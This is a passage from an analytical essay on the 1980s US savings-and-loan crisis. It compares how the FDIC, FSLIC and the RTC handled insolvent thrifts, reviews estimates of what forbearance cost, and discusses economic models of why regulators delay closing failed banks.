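The FDIC was better prepared than FSLIC and had more money and staff. According to FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis*, the FDIC began a monthly survey of the large savings banks in the late 1970s, and in 1980 it set up a team to plan for a wave of failures. According to *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte, 2017), the FDIC had $11 billion and over 3,500 employees in 1980, including 460 who specialised in liquidating banks, while FSLIC had $6 billion and 34 employees.

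The FDIC did not have enough money to close every savings bank that was insolvent at market prices. Many of them had assets worth 25% to 30% less than their debts. At a 25% loss, its $11 billion would have covered banks with $44 billion of assets, a little over a quarter of the savings banks the FDIC insured. In December 1980 Harry Keefe, chairman of Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, said publicly that the industry was bankrupt and that its failure would cost more than the FDIC had.

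The FDIC therefore did what FSLIC was doing and paid for mergers over time. It began in November 1981 with Greenwich Savings Bank in New York, which had $2.5 billion of assets. The expected cost of $465 million was more than the FDIC had reported for all its earlier failures combined. In 10 of its 17 savings bank mergers, the FDIC promised the buyer regular payments to cover the gap between what the acquired assets earned and what savings banks paid for their funds, plus a margin for expenses. If $100 million of mortgages earned 8% and funds cost 11%, the FDIC would pay $3 million a year plus the margin, and less once rates fell.

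The next table compares the two insurers. The thrift figures are sums of the FDIC's yearly estimates.

| Failures, 1981 to 1985 | Savings banks (FDIC) | Thrifts (FSLIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 17 | 238 |
| Assets ($ billion) | 23.8 | 83.1 |
| Share of the industry's 1980 assets | Just over 15% | 14% |
| Estimated cost ($ billion) | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| Cost as a share of the failed institutions' assets | 9% | 15% |

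By this measure, the richer insurer acted barely faster. The higher cost of thrift failures comes entirely from 1985, when bad loans had replaced high interest rates as the main problem. Through the end of 1984, failures of FSLIC-insured thrifts had cost about 8% of assets.

The insurers differed more in how they treated the institutions they left open. The FDIC practised forbearance too, through the net worth certificates that Congress authorised in 1982. It gave them to 29 savings banks with about $40 billion of assets, more than it merged. To qualify, a bank had to submit a detailed business plan and show that mismanagement had not caused its recent losses. The FDIC restricted executives' contracts, watched the banks closely and did not let them try to grow out of their problems.

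Of the 29 banks, 22 returned to profit without further help. The other seven cost the FDIC less than $420 million, or 4.1% of their assets, compared with 12% for the banks it had merged before the programme began. This comparison makes the programme look more effective than it was, because the FDIC had chosen banks with good managers and sound assets, and interest rates fell soon after it started. Still, the programme was a much safer way to wait than letting insolvent thrifts expand into property lending.

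In its history of the thrift crisis, the FDIC concludes that, unlike FSLIC, it had both the money to close failing savings banks and the will to control the others. The FDIC was judging its own record, and it also had the advantage that its savings banks were fewer and larger than FSLIC's thrifts, and many states restricted what they could buy. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to money rather than to staff, planning or independence from the industry. The FDIC also wanted to avoid cash payments, partly because its spending counted in the federal budget, which worried the Treasury.

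Five savings banks that had taken part in the FDIC's mergers failed in 1991 or 1992. The costs listed for them in the FDIC's savings bank history add up to $2.2 billion, as much as all 17 original mergers cost. The FDIC blames the lines of business the banks entered after deregulation, and most of them had been profitable between the mergers and their failures. Even so, the FDIC had also put off some of its costs, perhaps without knowing it, although it had the money to pay.

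### The same insurer in different places

Hundtofte used the split between the two insurers to compare forbearance across US states. Only 19 states had ever chartered savings banks, for reasons that went back to the nineteenth century. In those states, the FDIC insured more of the local mortgage lenders. Hundtofte measured forbearance as the share of a state's bank and thrift assets held by institutions that stayed open with capital below 3%. He found less forbearance in the states with savings banks.

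This is better evidence than a comparison of the two industries, because the old charters had no obvious connection with the local economy of the 1980s. It suggests the insurer made a difference. But states with more FDIC coverage benefited from its staff and habits as well as its money.

Hundtofte also compared the twelve Home Loan Bank districts and found persistent differences in how quickly they closed institutions during the crisis. All twelve depended on the same fund, so its lack of money cannot explain these differences. The local supervisors or the condition of the local thrifts must have mattered too.

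Evidence from other countries is less direct. According to Hundtofte's review of earlier research, regulators in most recent banking crises avoided closing banks that were short of capital. Scandinavian governments in the early 1990s acted quickly, took over weak banks and forced out shareholders, and their economies soon recovered. Japanese regulators were slow to recognise losses and encouraged banks to keep lending to weak borrowers, and the economy stagnated.

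These comparisons concern the effects of delay more than its causes. They do not measure how much money each government had when it decided what to do, so they cannot show that governments with less money waited longer. Hundtofte notes that both Japan and the United States recognised most of their losses only after setting up new supervisory bodies. That fits the idea that officials are slow to admit failures that happened under their own supervision, but new bodies often come with new money, which could also explain the timing.

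### New money after 1989

In August 1989, the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) abolished the Bank Board and FSLIC. The new Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts and decided when one had failed. The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) then sold or liquidated it, with $50 billion from Congress to cover the losses.

Closures rose sharply once the RTC had hired staff and worked out its procedures. It closed 155 thrifts in the second quarter of 1990, compared with the 222 that FSLIC had dealt with in all of 1988. By March 1993 it had closed 654, with $196 billion of deposits, according to GAO's *Resolution Trust Corporation* (1993). By comparison, the FDIC counts 563 thrift failures from 1980 to 1988.

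Deposit rates in Texas also fell. Insolvent thrifts there had been offering high rates to keep savers, which forced healthy banks and thrifts to raise theirs. Estimates put this "Texas premium" at half a percentage point or more. At half a point, a healthy thrift with $100 million of deposits paid an extra $500,000 a year in interest, more than twice what it paid for deposit insurance, including the special assessment.

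The timing only partly supports the view that the new money brought rates down. The premium peaked in mid-1987, two years before FIRREA. By 1988 the Home Loan Bank of Dallas was replacing insolvent thrifts' expensive deposits with cheaper ones, and the Southwest Plan was merging some of the thrifts that paid the highest rates. At the end of 1989, Texas banks paid only 0.08 points more than banks elsewhere.

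For the insolvent thrifts themselves, the premium kept rising in 1989 until Congress passed the act, then fell quickly. The FDIC attributes the fall to regulators finally having money to pay off costly deposits and take over the thrifts. Savers may also have felt safer once Congress put money behind the guarantee.

The surge in closures has several possible causes too. In 1989 a new president took office, and Congress abolished the old supervisor and tightened the capital rules. Officials at the new agencies could also blame every failure they found on their predecessors.

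### When the RTC ran out of money

The gaps in the RTC's funding are a better test, because its staff, powers and legal duties stayed much the same while the money stopped and started. Blum (1991), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told a House task force that resolutions "slowed dramatically" as the money for losses ran out.

| Quarter | Thrifts the RTC closed | Money for losses |
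|---|---|---|
| April to June 1990 | 155 | Part of the original $50 billion still available |
| January to March 1991 | 22 | Nearly exhausted; Congress added $30 billion in March |
| April to June 1991 | 56 | New money available |
| July to September 1991 | 127 planned | New money available |

The CBO thought the RTC could normally close about 75 thrifts a quarter, so measuring from the peak of 155 exaggerates the fall. The RTC may also have dealt with its easiest cases first. But closures more than doubled in the quarter after Congress approved new money, which is hard to explain except by the money.

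Funding affected closures even before the RTC ran out of money. In September 1991 the CBO's director, Reischauer (1991), explained that the RTC could not ask for bids on more thrifts unless it knew how much money it would get and when. A sale takes months to arrange, so uncertainty about the next funding vote could slow the agency.

Congress provided another $25 billion in December 1991, but the RTC could commit it only until 1 April 1992. The agency used $7 billion, and the remaining $18 billion expired. According to Reischauer (1992), the RTC's work on failed thrifts effectively stopped again in April. The CBO had expected the RTC to spend $40 billion net of its receipts in fiscal year 1992, but now thought the figure might be as low as zero.

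An opinion piece, American Banker's *Congress delays, the public pays*, complained that the House would not even let the RTC spend money it already had. In 1990 Congress had exempted money for existing deposit guarantees from the requirement to offset new spending, so the budget rules were not the obstacle this time. The RTC could not act without money, and Congress chose not to provide it, so both explanations of the 1980s delay apply here.

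A shortage of money was only one cause of the delay in closing thrifts. At the end of 1991, 33 thrifts with $41 billion of assets were still operating with negative tangible net worth. Most had been in that state for over a year, and a significant number since the early or mid-1980s. The OTS could have taken control of them without RTC money, and a 1991 law directed regulators to act sooner. The OTS dealt with 24 of them in the first four months of 1992, which Reischauer called tardy.

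Supervisors left some of the oldest cases alone even when they had both money and a legal duty to act. The OTS might have been waiting for the RTC, since taking control of a thrift is of limited use if nobody can afford to sell or close it afterwards. But that would not explain the delay for thrifts that had stayed open through 1990, when the RTC was closing up to 155 a quarter.

Officials tried to estimate the cost of delay. *The Resolution Trust Corporation and Congress, Part II* (2006), a history published by the FDIC, records that senators heard in January 1991 that waiting another quarter could add $750 million to $850 million to the cost. In September 1991 Reischauer estimated that about 900 thrifts that would need resolution, but that the RTC had not yet taken over, had lost $17 billion of market value during 1990. He added that earlier action could have avoided only part of this loss.

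The $17 billion works out at $4.25 billion a quarter, about five times the earlier estimate of what a quarter's delay would cost. The two figures cover different thrifts, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, the gap is a reason not to count everything an open thrift loses as the cost of leaving it open. If its office buildings are losing value, for example, they will lose just as much after the government takes them over.

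Some costs fell while the RTC was waiting. Later in 1992 the Congressional Budget Office cut its estimate for the whole clean-up by about $20 billion. It attributed part of the cut to earlier closures, which had removed weak competitors, so the lower estimate does not show that waiting added no costs.

### A year in the caseload

The shortfall in the fund's caseload grew by $6.4 billion in 1987, from $8.2 billion to $14.6 billion, which shows how waiting could cost more than the fund had to spend. The law passed that August left the fund with about $5.75 billion a year from borrowing and other income. If the fund had spent all of that on the shortfall, the shortfall would still have grown by $650 million that year.

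The thrifts in the caseload changed during the year, though. Some left and others joined, and the number rose from 183 to 205. The average shortfall rose from $45 million to $71 million. With 183 thrifts at the year-end average, the total shortfall would have been about $13 billion, so the extra 22 thrifts account for about $1.6 billion of the $6.4 billion increase.

The other $4.8 billion arose because the average thrift was in worse condition. Some of that came from thrifts that lost money while they waited to be closed, and some probably came from newcomers in worse condition than the thrifts they replaced. Thrifts also reported old losses late. A loan that went bad in 1985 might not reduce a thrift's reported net worth until 1987, and closing the thrift in 1986 would not have recovered the money.

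In early 1987 the Bank Board's chairman said that 347 thrifts were losing $6 million a day, a figure that has similar problems. At that rate, the 22 months between his request for money in October 1985 and the new law would have cost about $4 billion. But the figure covers only losses the thrifts reported, and it does not separate losses caused by waiting from those the fund would have inherited anyway.

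### The CBO's $66 billion

To properly measure the cost of waiting, a study has to estimate what each thrift would have cost if the fund had closed it earlier. Philip Bartholomew of the CBO made such an estimate in June 1991. According to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*, Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House banking committee, had asked for it because regulators were considering relaxing the rules again.

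Bartholomew studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had paid to resolve since 1980 or expected to resolve in 1991. On average, they had negative tangible net worth for 38 months before the government acted. The total cost was $127 billion in 1990 dollars. He estimated that resolving them all as each became insolvent would have cost $61 billion, which puts the cost of forbearance at $66 billion.

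A thrift's books usually understate its losses when it becomes insolvent, so Bartholomew could not just use its reported net worth as the early cost. He used a statistical model to estimate the losses hidden in its assets and the expense of closing it. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, makes this point against a critic who thought the CBO had relied on book values.

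The $66 billion works out to an extra $1.5 million for each month a thrift stayed open. The chairman's $6 million a day is about $0.5 million a month for each of his 347 thrifts. Part of the difference is inflation, and the CBO's sample also includes the very expensive failures of 1988 and later. Reported losses also leave out declines in asset value that thrifts have not acknowledged.

### Why counting only failed thrifts misleads

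Bartholomew's sample contains only thrifts that failed. Because it leaves out those that recovered, it can make waiting look expensive even when waiting saved money.

Suppose there are ten thrifts like the one in the example, each with a $20 million shortfall. Six recover when interest rates fall, and the other four fail later at a cost of $45 million each.

| Cost to the fund ($ million) | Close all ten now | Wait |
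|---|---|---|
| Six thrifts that would recover | 120 | 0 |
| Four thrifts that would fail later | 80 | 180 |
| All ten | 200 | 180 |

Waiting saves the fund $20 million here. A study of only the four failures would compare $180 million with $80 million and report that waiting had cost $100 million. The fund could have saved that $100 million only if it had known in advance which four to close.

The CBO was aware of the problem. It found about 345 thrifts that had been insolvent at some time in the 1980s but were solvent in 1991. Allowing for those that might stay healthy reduced the $66 billion by only $1.5 billion, partly because the CBO expected 70% of the 345 to fail eventually.

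That forecast may have been too pessimistic, but even a much better outcome would not have changed the conclusion. The average thrift in the study would have cost $54 million to close promptly. At that price, closing all 345 recovered thrifts would have cost another $18.6 billion. If all of them had stayed healthy, the cost of waiting would still have been about $47 billion. Counting thrifts that recovered and then merged before 1991 would reduce that figure further, but it would take a great many of them to bring it to zero.

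Leaving out the recovered thrifts can also hide a cost. If the government had taken over the six thrifts that recovered in the example and sold them after rates fell, it could have kept some of the profit. Under forbearance, the owners kept the profit and the fund paid for the four failures.

### Following thrifts from 1979

DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, avoided the selection problem by choosing thrifts without regard to which ones later failed. They began with the 996 thrifts that did not meet the capital rules at the end of 1979, about a quarter of the industry. After removing 44 that closed or merged in 1980, they followed the other 952 until July 1992.

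They first estimated what closing all 952 thrifts in 1980 would have cost. They valued each thrift's loans and deposits by comparing the interest rates on its books with market rates. They then added the expense of closing the thrifts and selling their buildings and equipment, which brought the total to $8.36 billion. More pessimistic assumptions about how long the loans would last raised the estimate to at most $14.71 billion.

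By July 1992, regulators had closed 361 of the thrifts directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion. Most of that spending came years after 1980, so a much smaller sum set aside in 1980 could have covered it with interest. DeGennaro and Thomson therefore valued the later closures at $20.34 billion in mid-1980 money. On that basis, waiting cost about $12 billion more than prompt closure, or almost $6 billion more on the most pessimistic assumptions.

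The true gap was probably larger. The calculation left out thrifts that had merged into others that later failed, some thrifts that were still open in 1992 but likely to fail, and the tax breaks for buyers. It also relied on FSLIC's own cost estimates, which turned out to be on average 26% too low for 1984 to 1987.

However, taking over the thrifts early might have cost more than the study estimates. The study prices the mortgages at the end of 1979, before short-term interest rates peaked at more than 16% in 1981. A fund that took over 952 thrifts in 1980 would have had to find buyers quickly for about $140 billion of assets. If it had kept the mortgages instead, it would have taken the same losses on them as the thrifts did.

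The fund also could not have paid for prompt closures. Even the lower estimate of their cost, $8.36 billion, exceeded the $6.5 billion it held at the end of 1980, and DeGennaro and Thomson accept that regulators could not have acted decisively against so many thrifts without new money. Their result is therefore better evidence of what the government lost by not funding closures than of any loss from the Bank Board's decision not to order them.

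The result also does not show that every form of waiting was expensive. A large part of the later losses came from what thrifts did after 1982 with new powers and little supervision. The savings banks' experience suggests that a strict supervisor could have avoided some of those losses without closing the thrifts. But few weak thrifts became strong under the forbearance they actually received. In a related study cited by DeGennaro and Thomson, only 39 of the 300 largest thrifts with low capital in 1979 had net worth above 5% of assets ten years later.

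### Whether forbearance paid after 1985

The industry's problems had changed by 1985, so the case for waiting has to be judged again from that point. Benston and Carhill (1992), in *FSLIC forbearance and the thrift debacle*, thought waiting still made financial sense because many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks. Keeping a thrift open can cost less than a forced sale if it avoids dangerous loans and has a fair chance of recovery.

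Kane and Yu extended their market-value estimates to 1989. By their estimates, the combined shortfall of insolvent thrifts rose from $31.8 billion at the end of 1985 to $45.5 billion a year later, barely changed in 1987, and reached $50.7 billion in 1988.

Kane and Yu's results give some support to Benston and Carhill. Between 1986 and 1989, 747 thrifts recovered and 685 became insolvent. Kane and Yu also found that, leaving aside the harm to healthy competitors, waiting up to a year to resolve a thrift would have produced a gain about as often as a loss. But the fund had no rule for ending the wait after a year, and it left many thrifts open much longer.

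The disagreement depends heavily on how one prices the fund's guarantee. An insolvent thrift's owners have lost their capital, and the fund's promise to depositors keeps the business going. Kane and Yu treat the shortfall as capital the fund has invested, and argue that the fund should have earned the 20% a year a private investor would expect. That adds a charge of $10.1 billion for 1989, compared with $4.1 billion at an interest rate of 8%.

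The higher rate makes sense for measuring the subsidy to the owners, because no private investor would have backed these thrifts for a low return. It is less suitable for measuring what taxpayers finally paid, since the government did not borrow at 20%. Kane and Yu's estimates also depend on the cost of disposing of a failed thrift's assets. They put the bill for clearing up all the insolvent thrifts in 1989, including the missed returns, at $119.6 billion if disposal cost 9% of assets and $162.7 billion if it cost 15%.

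Despite these doubts, Kane and Yu have the better argument about the period as a whole. Benston and Carhill show that many managers behaved sensibly, but a few reckless thrifts could cost the fund more than it saved on the careful ones. The fund also gained little from the recoveries.

### The final bill and the wider damage

The whole crisis cost just over $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion, according to GAO figures in the FDIC history. The national commission estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion. The difference overstates the cost of waiting, because many of the thrifts that failed later were still solvent in 1983, and a dollar was worth less by the time the government paid. With interest at 8%, $25 billion in 1983 would have grown to about $43 billion by 1990.

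None of these totals includes the effect on the rest of the economy. Insolvent thrifts financed offices and houses that nobody needed and bid up deposit rates for everyone else. DeGennaro and Thomson cite a CBO estimate that this misuse of capital reduced national output by $200 billion between 1981 and 1990, and that the total would probably reach about $500 billion by 2000.

Hundtofte found that states with more forbearance had faster growth in house prices, more new jobs and more job losses while the forbearance lasted. After 1989 their property markets fell further, and their output declined by an average of more than 3% relative to other states. The early boom may help explain why forbearance was popular locally, since a state with many insolvent thrifts could appear to be doing well for several years.

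## Why a body that must pay for a failure is slow to admit it

The history of the thrift fund suggests a general argument about delay, with four premises:

1. A body decides whether a failure officially exists.
2. Once it recognises the failure, it must respond.
3. The response costs more than the body has.
4. The cost of keeping quiet comes later, or falls on someone else.

If all four are true, the body does better by putting off recognition, and nobody in it has to be corrupt or incompetent.

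The thrift fund only partly fits this pattern. The Bank Board decided when a thrift had failed, using accounting rules it had written. But it did not control the finding that the fund itself was insolvent. GAO made that finding, which contradicted the Bank Board's figures.

Recognition also obliged the Bank Board to do less than the argument implies, since Wolf reported that FSLIC acted on only about half of its serious cases in 1986. But even without closures, accepted cases added to the liabilities in the fund's accounts, and the finding that the fund was insolvent made thrifts write off their prepaid premiums.

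In 1984 the fund could probably have dealt with its worst cases, but by the end of 1986 it plainly could not afford to act. The last premise fits best, because insured savers had no reason to leave an insolvent thrift and taxpayers eventually paid most of the bill. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson 1993) quotes a congressional economist on people who want to postpone costs "so that they will be incurred on someone else's watch."

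### Not knowing, not saying and not acting

When an insolvent thrift stays open, it is hard to tell from outside whether its supervisor has not noticed, has noticed and kept quiet, or has said so and done nothing. The four premises explain why a supervisor might keep quiet. They explain little about one that does not know, and they would have to be broadened somewhat to cover one that speaks up but does not act.

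Sometimes officials really don't know that an institution is in trouble. Horn (1985), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, testified that her bank first became aware of possible trouble at Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati on 4 March 1985, the day a securities dealer closed and left Home State facing losses larger than its capital. But the Federal Reserve did not insure Home State, so it had less reason to know than the insurer did.

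The Bank Board came closest to keeping quiet about a problem it knew it had in July 1985, when its chairman played down his own economists' estimate to senators. By early 1987, the chairman was asking for money and GAO had found the fund insolvent. Wolf told Congress that the Bank Board "has been forced to allow these S&Ls to operate" to preserve the fund's resources. Lack of money can explain the inaction from then on, but officials were by then mostly open about the problem.

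Thomson instead puts the fund's economic insolvency in the early 1980s and says official recognition began only in 1987. He cites Edward Kane's estimate that the cost of a clean-up had reached $100 billion by 1982, which Richard Pratt, a former Bank Board chairman, supported in 1990. Thomson's dates suggest a delay of five years or more, but they cannot show that a shortage of money caused it. He counts the failure as recognised when Congress passed laws supplying money, so by his definition recognition cannot come before the money. GAO's finding came about six months before the 1987 law.

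The three cases call for different remedies. More examiners help a supervisor that does not know about the problem, and an outside auditor can expose one that keeps quiet about it. Neither helps much when a supervisor has already admitted the problem but cannot pay for it.

### A fund with 6 and a bill for 10

Suppose a body holds $6 billion and faces a failure that would cost $10 billion to fix today. If that cost grows by 20% a year, it reaches $14.4 billion after two years. If the body invests its money at 8%, it has about $7.0 billion by then. The gap has grown from $4 billion to $7.4 billion, so the body cannot close it by saving.

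Individual thrifts could get worse far faster than that. Wolf describes Empire Savings and Loan in Texas, whose assets grew from $12 million to $315 million by December 1983. The Bank Board closed it three months later, with expected losses of more than $142 million, almost twelve times the assets it had started with.

Now suppose that admitting the failure without fixing it costs the body another $3 billion, perhaps because healthy members leave and stop paying premiums. There are three possible outcomes:

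- The body admits the failure and the legislature supplies the missing money at once. The total cost is $10 billion.
- The body admits the failure and the money takes two years to arrive. The total is $17.4 billion, including the penalty.
- The body keeps quiet and the money arrives in two years anyway, when nobody can ignore the failure any longer. The total is $14.4 billion.

Admitting the failure saves $4.4 billion if the money comes at once and costs $3 billion if it does not. A body that bore the whole cost would admit the failure if it thought the chance of getting the money at once was better than 41%. If other people will pay most of the increase in the bill, the body needs much better odds before it will admit the failure.

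| Share of the extra $4.4 billion that the body bears | Chance of immediate money at which admitting pays |
|---|---|
| All | Above 41% |
| Half | Above 58% |
| A quarter | Above 73% |
| None | Never, unless the money is certain |

Without the penalty, a body that bore any of the growth in losses would gain by admitting the failure whenever there was some chance of getting money immediately. A shortage of money therefore doesn't explain silence unless the body also expects to suffer for admitting a problem it cannot fix.

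The example also treats the failure as a single thing, but the thrift fund could deal with its failures one at a time. With $6 billion, it could fix 60% of the problem immediately and let the remaining $4 billion grow to $5.76 billion, for a total of $11.76 billion instead of $14.4 billion. This works only if the body can admit part of the failure without drawing attention to the rest. Selling one thrift's bad property loans makes that difficult, because the price shows roughly what similar loans are worth elsewhere.

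### What the formal models assume

Economists have several models of regulators who close banks too late, and most of them do not need a shortage of money.

Mailath and Mester's *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (1994) treats closure as a game between a bank and its regulator. The lecture slides *Economics of Banking* (2025) give a simple version. In each of two rounds, a bank takes in deposits and chooses a safe or a risky investment. After seeing the first choice, the regulator closes the bank or lets it continue. The regulator must cover depositors' losses, and it pays an extra cost whenever it liquidates the bank.

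In this example, a bank has $100 million of deposits in each round. The safe investment earns 5%. The risky one earns 25% with a probability of 80% and otherwise loses everything. With these numbers, a bank that stays open will choose the risky investment in the second round. If it also chose the risky investment in the first round, the regulator compares the following expected costs.

| Cost of liquidating the bank ($ million) | Expected cost of closing now ($ million) | Expected cost of waiting ($ million) |
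|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 30 | 50.0 | 42.8 |

The regulator closes the bank in the first row and leaves it open in the second. The cut-off for the cost of liquidation, above which the regulator waits, is (1 − p)(1 − 2pρ)/p² per dollar of deposits, where p is the chance that the risky investment succeeds and ρ is its return. In this example it is $18.75 million. A high liquidation cost favours waiting because closing the bank now makes that cost certain, while a bank left open has a 64% chance of succeeding twice and never needing liquidation.

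This regulator has perfect information, hides nothing and can always pay. It delays only because closing the bank is costly, and the bank takes more risk because it expects the delay.

A model by Rafael Repullo, in the same slides, gives almost the opposite result, that having to pay for failures can make an insurer too quick to close banks. An insurer that covers a bank's losses gets nothing if the bank recovers, so it may close banks that society would rather keep. Suppose a bank with $100 million of deposits has assets that could be sold today for $80 million, closing it costs another $20 million, and its investments will eventually pay either $130 million or nothing. Closing it is best for society if the chance of success is below 53%, but an insurer that bears the full cost of closure will close it at any chance below 67%.

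The insurer in Repullo's model can pay whatever it owes. Suppose instead that it has only $10 million and others must cover the rest. Closing the bank now costs $40 million, a $20 million shortfall plus $20 million for the closure, so the insurer loses everything it has. If it waits, it loses the $10 million only if the investments fail, so it prefers to wait however poor the odds are. An insolvent insurer therefore has the same reason to gamble as an insolvent thrift. This seems to be the best theoretical case for thinking that an insurer's lack of money makes it slower to close a failed bank.

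Regulators may also delay closing banks to protect their own reputations. In a 1993 model by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, outsiders cannot see how well a regulator monitors its banks, so they judge it partly by whether the banks fail. The regulator therefore closes banks later than would be best for society, and banks respond by taking more risk. The model fits the Bank Board, which had chartered many of the thrifts it later had to close. In *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), Boot and Thakor say that regulators' growing range of policy tools has made their conflict with taxpayers harder to contain.

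*Information Management in Banking Crises* (Shapiro and Skeie, 2013) comes closest to the thrift fund's situation, because outsiders in its model do not know how costly it is for the regulator to raise money. The regulator deals with two banks in turn, and the second bank's owners and depositors draw conclusions from how it treats the first. A regulator that can raise money cheaply may leave a bad bank alone so that other banks do not count on a rescue, while one that finds money expensive may rescue a bank it would rather leave, so that depositors elsewhere do not panic.

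Ireland, for example, guaranteed its banks although the banking sector was too large for the state to support. The guarantee prevented runs until the European Union helped. A body that cannot pay for a failure can evidently respond by promising too much.

The difference from the thrift fund probably arises because depositors in this model have no insurance. Suppose deposits pay 10%, a downturn has a 50% chance of happening, and an unsound bank would return only 60 cents on the dollar in a downturn. Depositors will stay only if they think the bank is at least 60% likely to be sound. Savers at American thrifts did not need to make that calculation. The Bank Board could leave insolvent thrifts open without their losing deposits, so it had less need to prove it could pay.

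Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argue in *Too many to fail* that a regulator has more reason to rescue banks when several fail at once. If one of two banks fails, the other can buy it. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would make worse use of the assets, so the regulator may find it cheaper to rescue one or both. Because the regulator cannot credibly promise to refuse a rescue, banks have a reason to make similar investments and fail together. This affects small banks more, because a small bank has much less chance of buying a failed large bank than a large bank has of buying a failed small one.

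The thrifts did not need this incentive to hold similar assets, since mortgage lending was their business. But the model captures how buyers for failed thrifts disappeared after 1982. It is less useful for explaining why regulators were slow to admit failures, because the model's regulator can always raise money at some cost and has nothing to hide.

The regulators in these models know what state their banks are in. Bénabou (2013) explains in *Groupthink* how members of a group might persuade themselves that bad news is not true. Each member gets some pleasure from expecting the project to go well, and can either accept a bad signal or put it out of mind. Denial leads to bad decisions later. If members will also be hurt by one another's bad decisions, the truth is more unpleasant and they have a stronger reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion."

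Suppose good news has a probability of 80%, and effort on the project is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad news. If more than 40% of each member's payoff depends on the others, realism and denial can both be stable for some strengths of the wish to stay hopeful. Worse news may then end denial by making it too harmful to continue, but it can also drive a realistic group into denial if members' payoffs depend heavily on one another or they began very confident.

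This is the closest any of the models comes to the claim that people do not see problems they cannot afford. But the cause is dread, and people can dread things other than a shortage of money. Bénabou cites evidence that many people avoid tests for HIV or inherited cancer risks even in countries with universal health insurance. Funding the response may not cure that kind of denial.

Some officials in the early 1980s may have been in denial about the thrifts' losses, or they may just have expected interest rates to fall. In March 1987, Wolf opposed a proposal to let thrifts spread loan losses over as long as twenty years, warning that "regulators and others may begin believing the fiction."

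### Other insurers that ran short

Ohio had a private insurer for thrifts outside the federal system. When ESM Government Securities, a Florida dealer, closed in March 1985, Home State, one of the insured thrifts, faced potential losses of about $145 million. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (1986) notes that this was more than Home State's capital and the insurer's entire $130 million combined. Savers at other thrifts panicked, and within two weeks the state had closed 70 of them (Los Angeles Times, *70 S&Ls Shut by Ohio to Stem Depositor Panic*). Maryland's private insurer collapsed after similar runs that May.

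Both insurers were too small to cover their losses, but they could not put off dealing with them for years as FSLIC did, because their savers had no federal guarantee and would not wait. An insurer can keep quiet about losses much more easily if a richer body backs it.

Kane (1987), in *Who Should Learn What From the Failure and Delayed Bailout*, blames the Ohio fund's trouble before March 1985 on weaknesses in its systems for gathering information and enforcing rules. He regards the fund as a small version of FSLIC. If he is right, the trouble began with poor supervision, and the shortage of money mattered mainly at the end.

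The FDIC's fund for banks ran short at the start of the 1990s. It held over $10 billion in September 1990, but on 1 April 1992 Reischauer (1992) testified for the Congressional Budget Office that this balance had disappeared. He expected a deficit of $4.7 billion by the end of September 1992. The FDIC had forecast a larger deficit, $9.6 billion, in October 1991.

The Office of Management and Budget, which had opposed cash spending on thrifts ten years earlier, made the highest official estimate. It expected failed banks to cost $72 billion from 1992 to 1995, while the Congressional Budget Office projected $43 billion. The administration does not appear to have been understating the expected losses. But it also wanted to count savings from its proposed changes to deposit insurance against other spending, and a larger projected loss could have made those savings look bigger.

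In late 1991 Congress let the fund borrow an additional $25 billion to cover losses, as well as working capital against its assets, so money was not the immediate obstacle to closing banks. Reischauer still expected regulators to avoid closing banks in 1992 unless absolutely necessary, based on guidance given to bank examiners in December 1991 and public statements by the FDIC's chairman. So regulators could be slow to close banks even when they had money and the fund's deficit was public knowledge. Far fewer banks failed than Reischauer had projected, and the fund was back in surplus by the end of 1993.

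The clearest exception to the pattern came after the 2008 financial crisis. The FDIC's insurance fund fell into deficit in 2009, yet the agency closed 157 banks in 2010, more than in any other year of the crisis. It still had cash because it could collect several years of premiums in advance and borrow from the Treasury. The third premise would therefore be more accurate if it referred to the money a body can raise in time rather than the money it holds. In 1987, FSLIC held too little money and could not raise enough in time.

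### An auditor with no bill to pay

GAO, which formally found the fund insolvent, did not have to close any thrifts. This is good evidence for having one body judge whether a fund is solvent and another pay for failures. But separating the two jobs has limits, since Congress still took months to act and supplied too little money.

An auditor also depends on accounting rules. Wolf gave the example of a $10 million loan due in one year with 10% interest. The thrift lets the borrower repay it in ten yearly instalments of $1 million with no interest. Under an accounting standard then in force, the thrift records no loss, because it still expects to receive $10 million in total. But at 10% interest, the instalments are worth only about $6.1 million today. The auditor can still object if the borrower looks unlikely to pay, but even if every payment arrives on time, the thrift has a loss of about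 $3.9 million that its books don't show.

### Money promised in advance

When a body is afraid to admit a problem it cannot fix, someone can promise the money before asking it to report what it finds. American regulators did something like this in 2009, when they tested whether large banks had enough capital to survive a deeper recession. Shapiro and Skeie cite research that attributes the tests' credibility partly to the government's earlier commitment to provide any capital the banks needed. Officials could disclose how much capital a bank lacked because they had already told the public where it could come from.

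Money may not have been the only reason for that openness. In Shapiro and Skeie's own model, regulators reveal more when the market is already pessimistic, as it was by 2009, because reliable information can then prevent runs on sound banks.

The Resolution Trust Corporation's interrupted funding shows that money affects the pace of closures, but the reluctance to close banks in 1992 shows that money is not always enough. Promising money can also encourage risk. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, banks take similar risks because they expect a rescue, so it matters whether the money protects only depositors or owners too. The regulator can discourage this risk-taking by taking a large share of a rescued bank from its owners, but if it takes too much, the owners no longer have enough at stake to run the bank well.

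Cash accounting records spending only when money goes out, so a promise to pay later can look free until the payment is due. Reischauer told the Senate that this method did not encourage policymakers to face long-term shortfalls in the insurance funds. He agreed that the accounting needed to change but thought the administration's alternative was not ready.

### Rules that force a closure

Through the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, Congress tried to limit regulators' discretion over weak banks. According to the FDIC history, lawmakers had earlier urged regulators to be lenient, but were now unwilling to leave them free to keep weak banks open.

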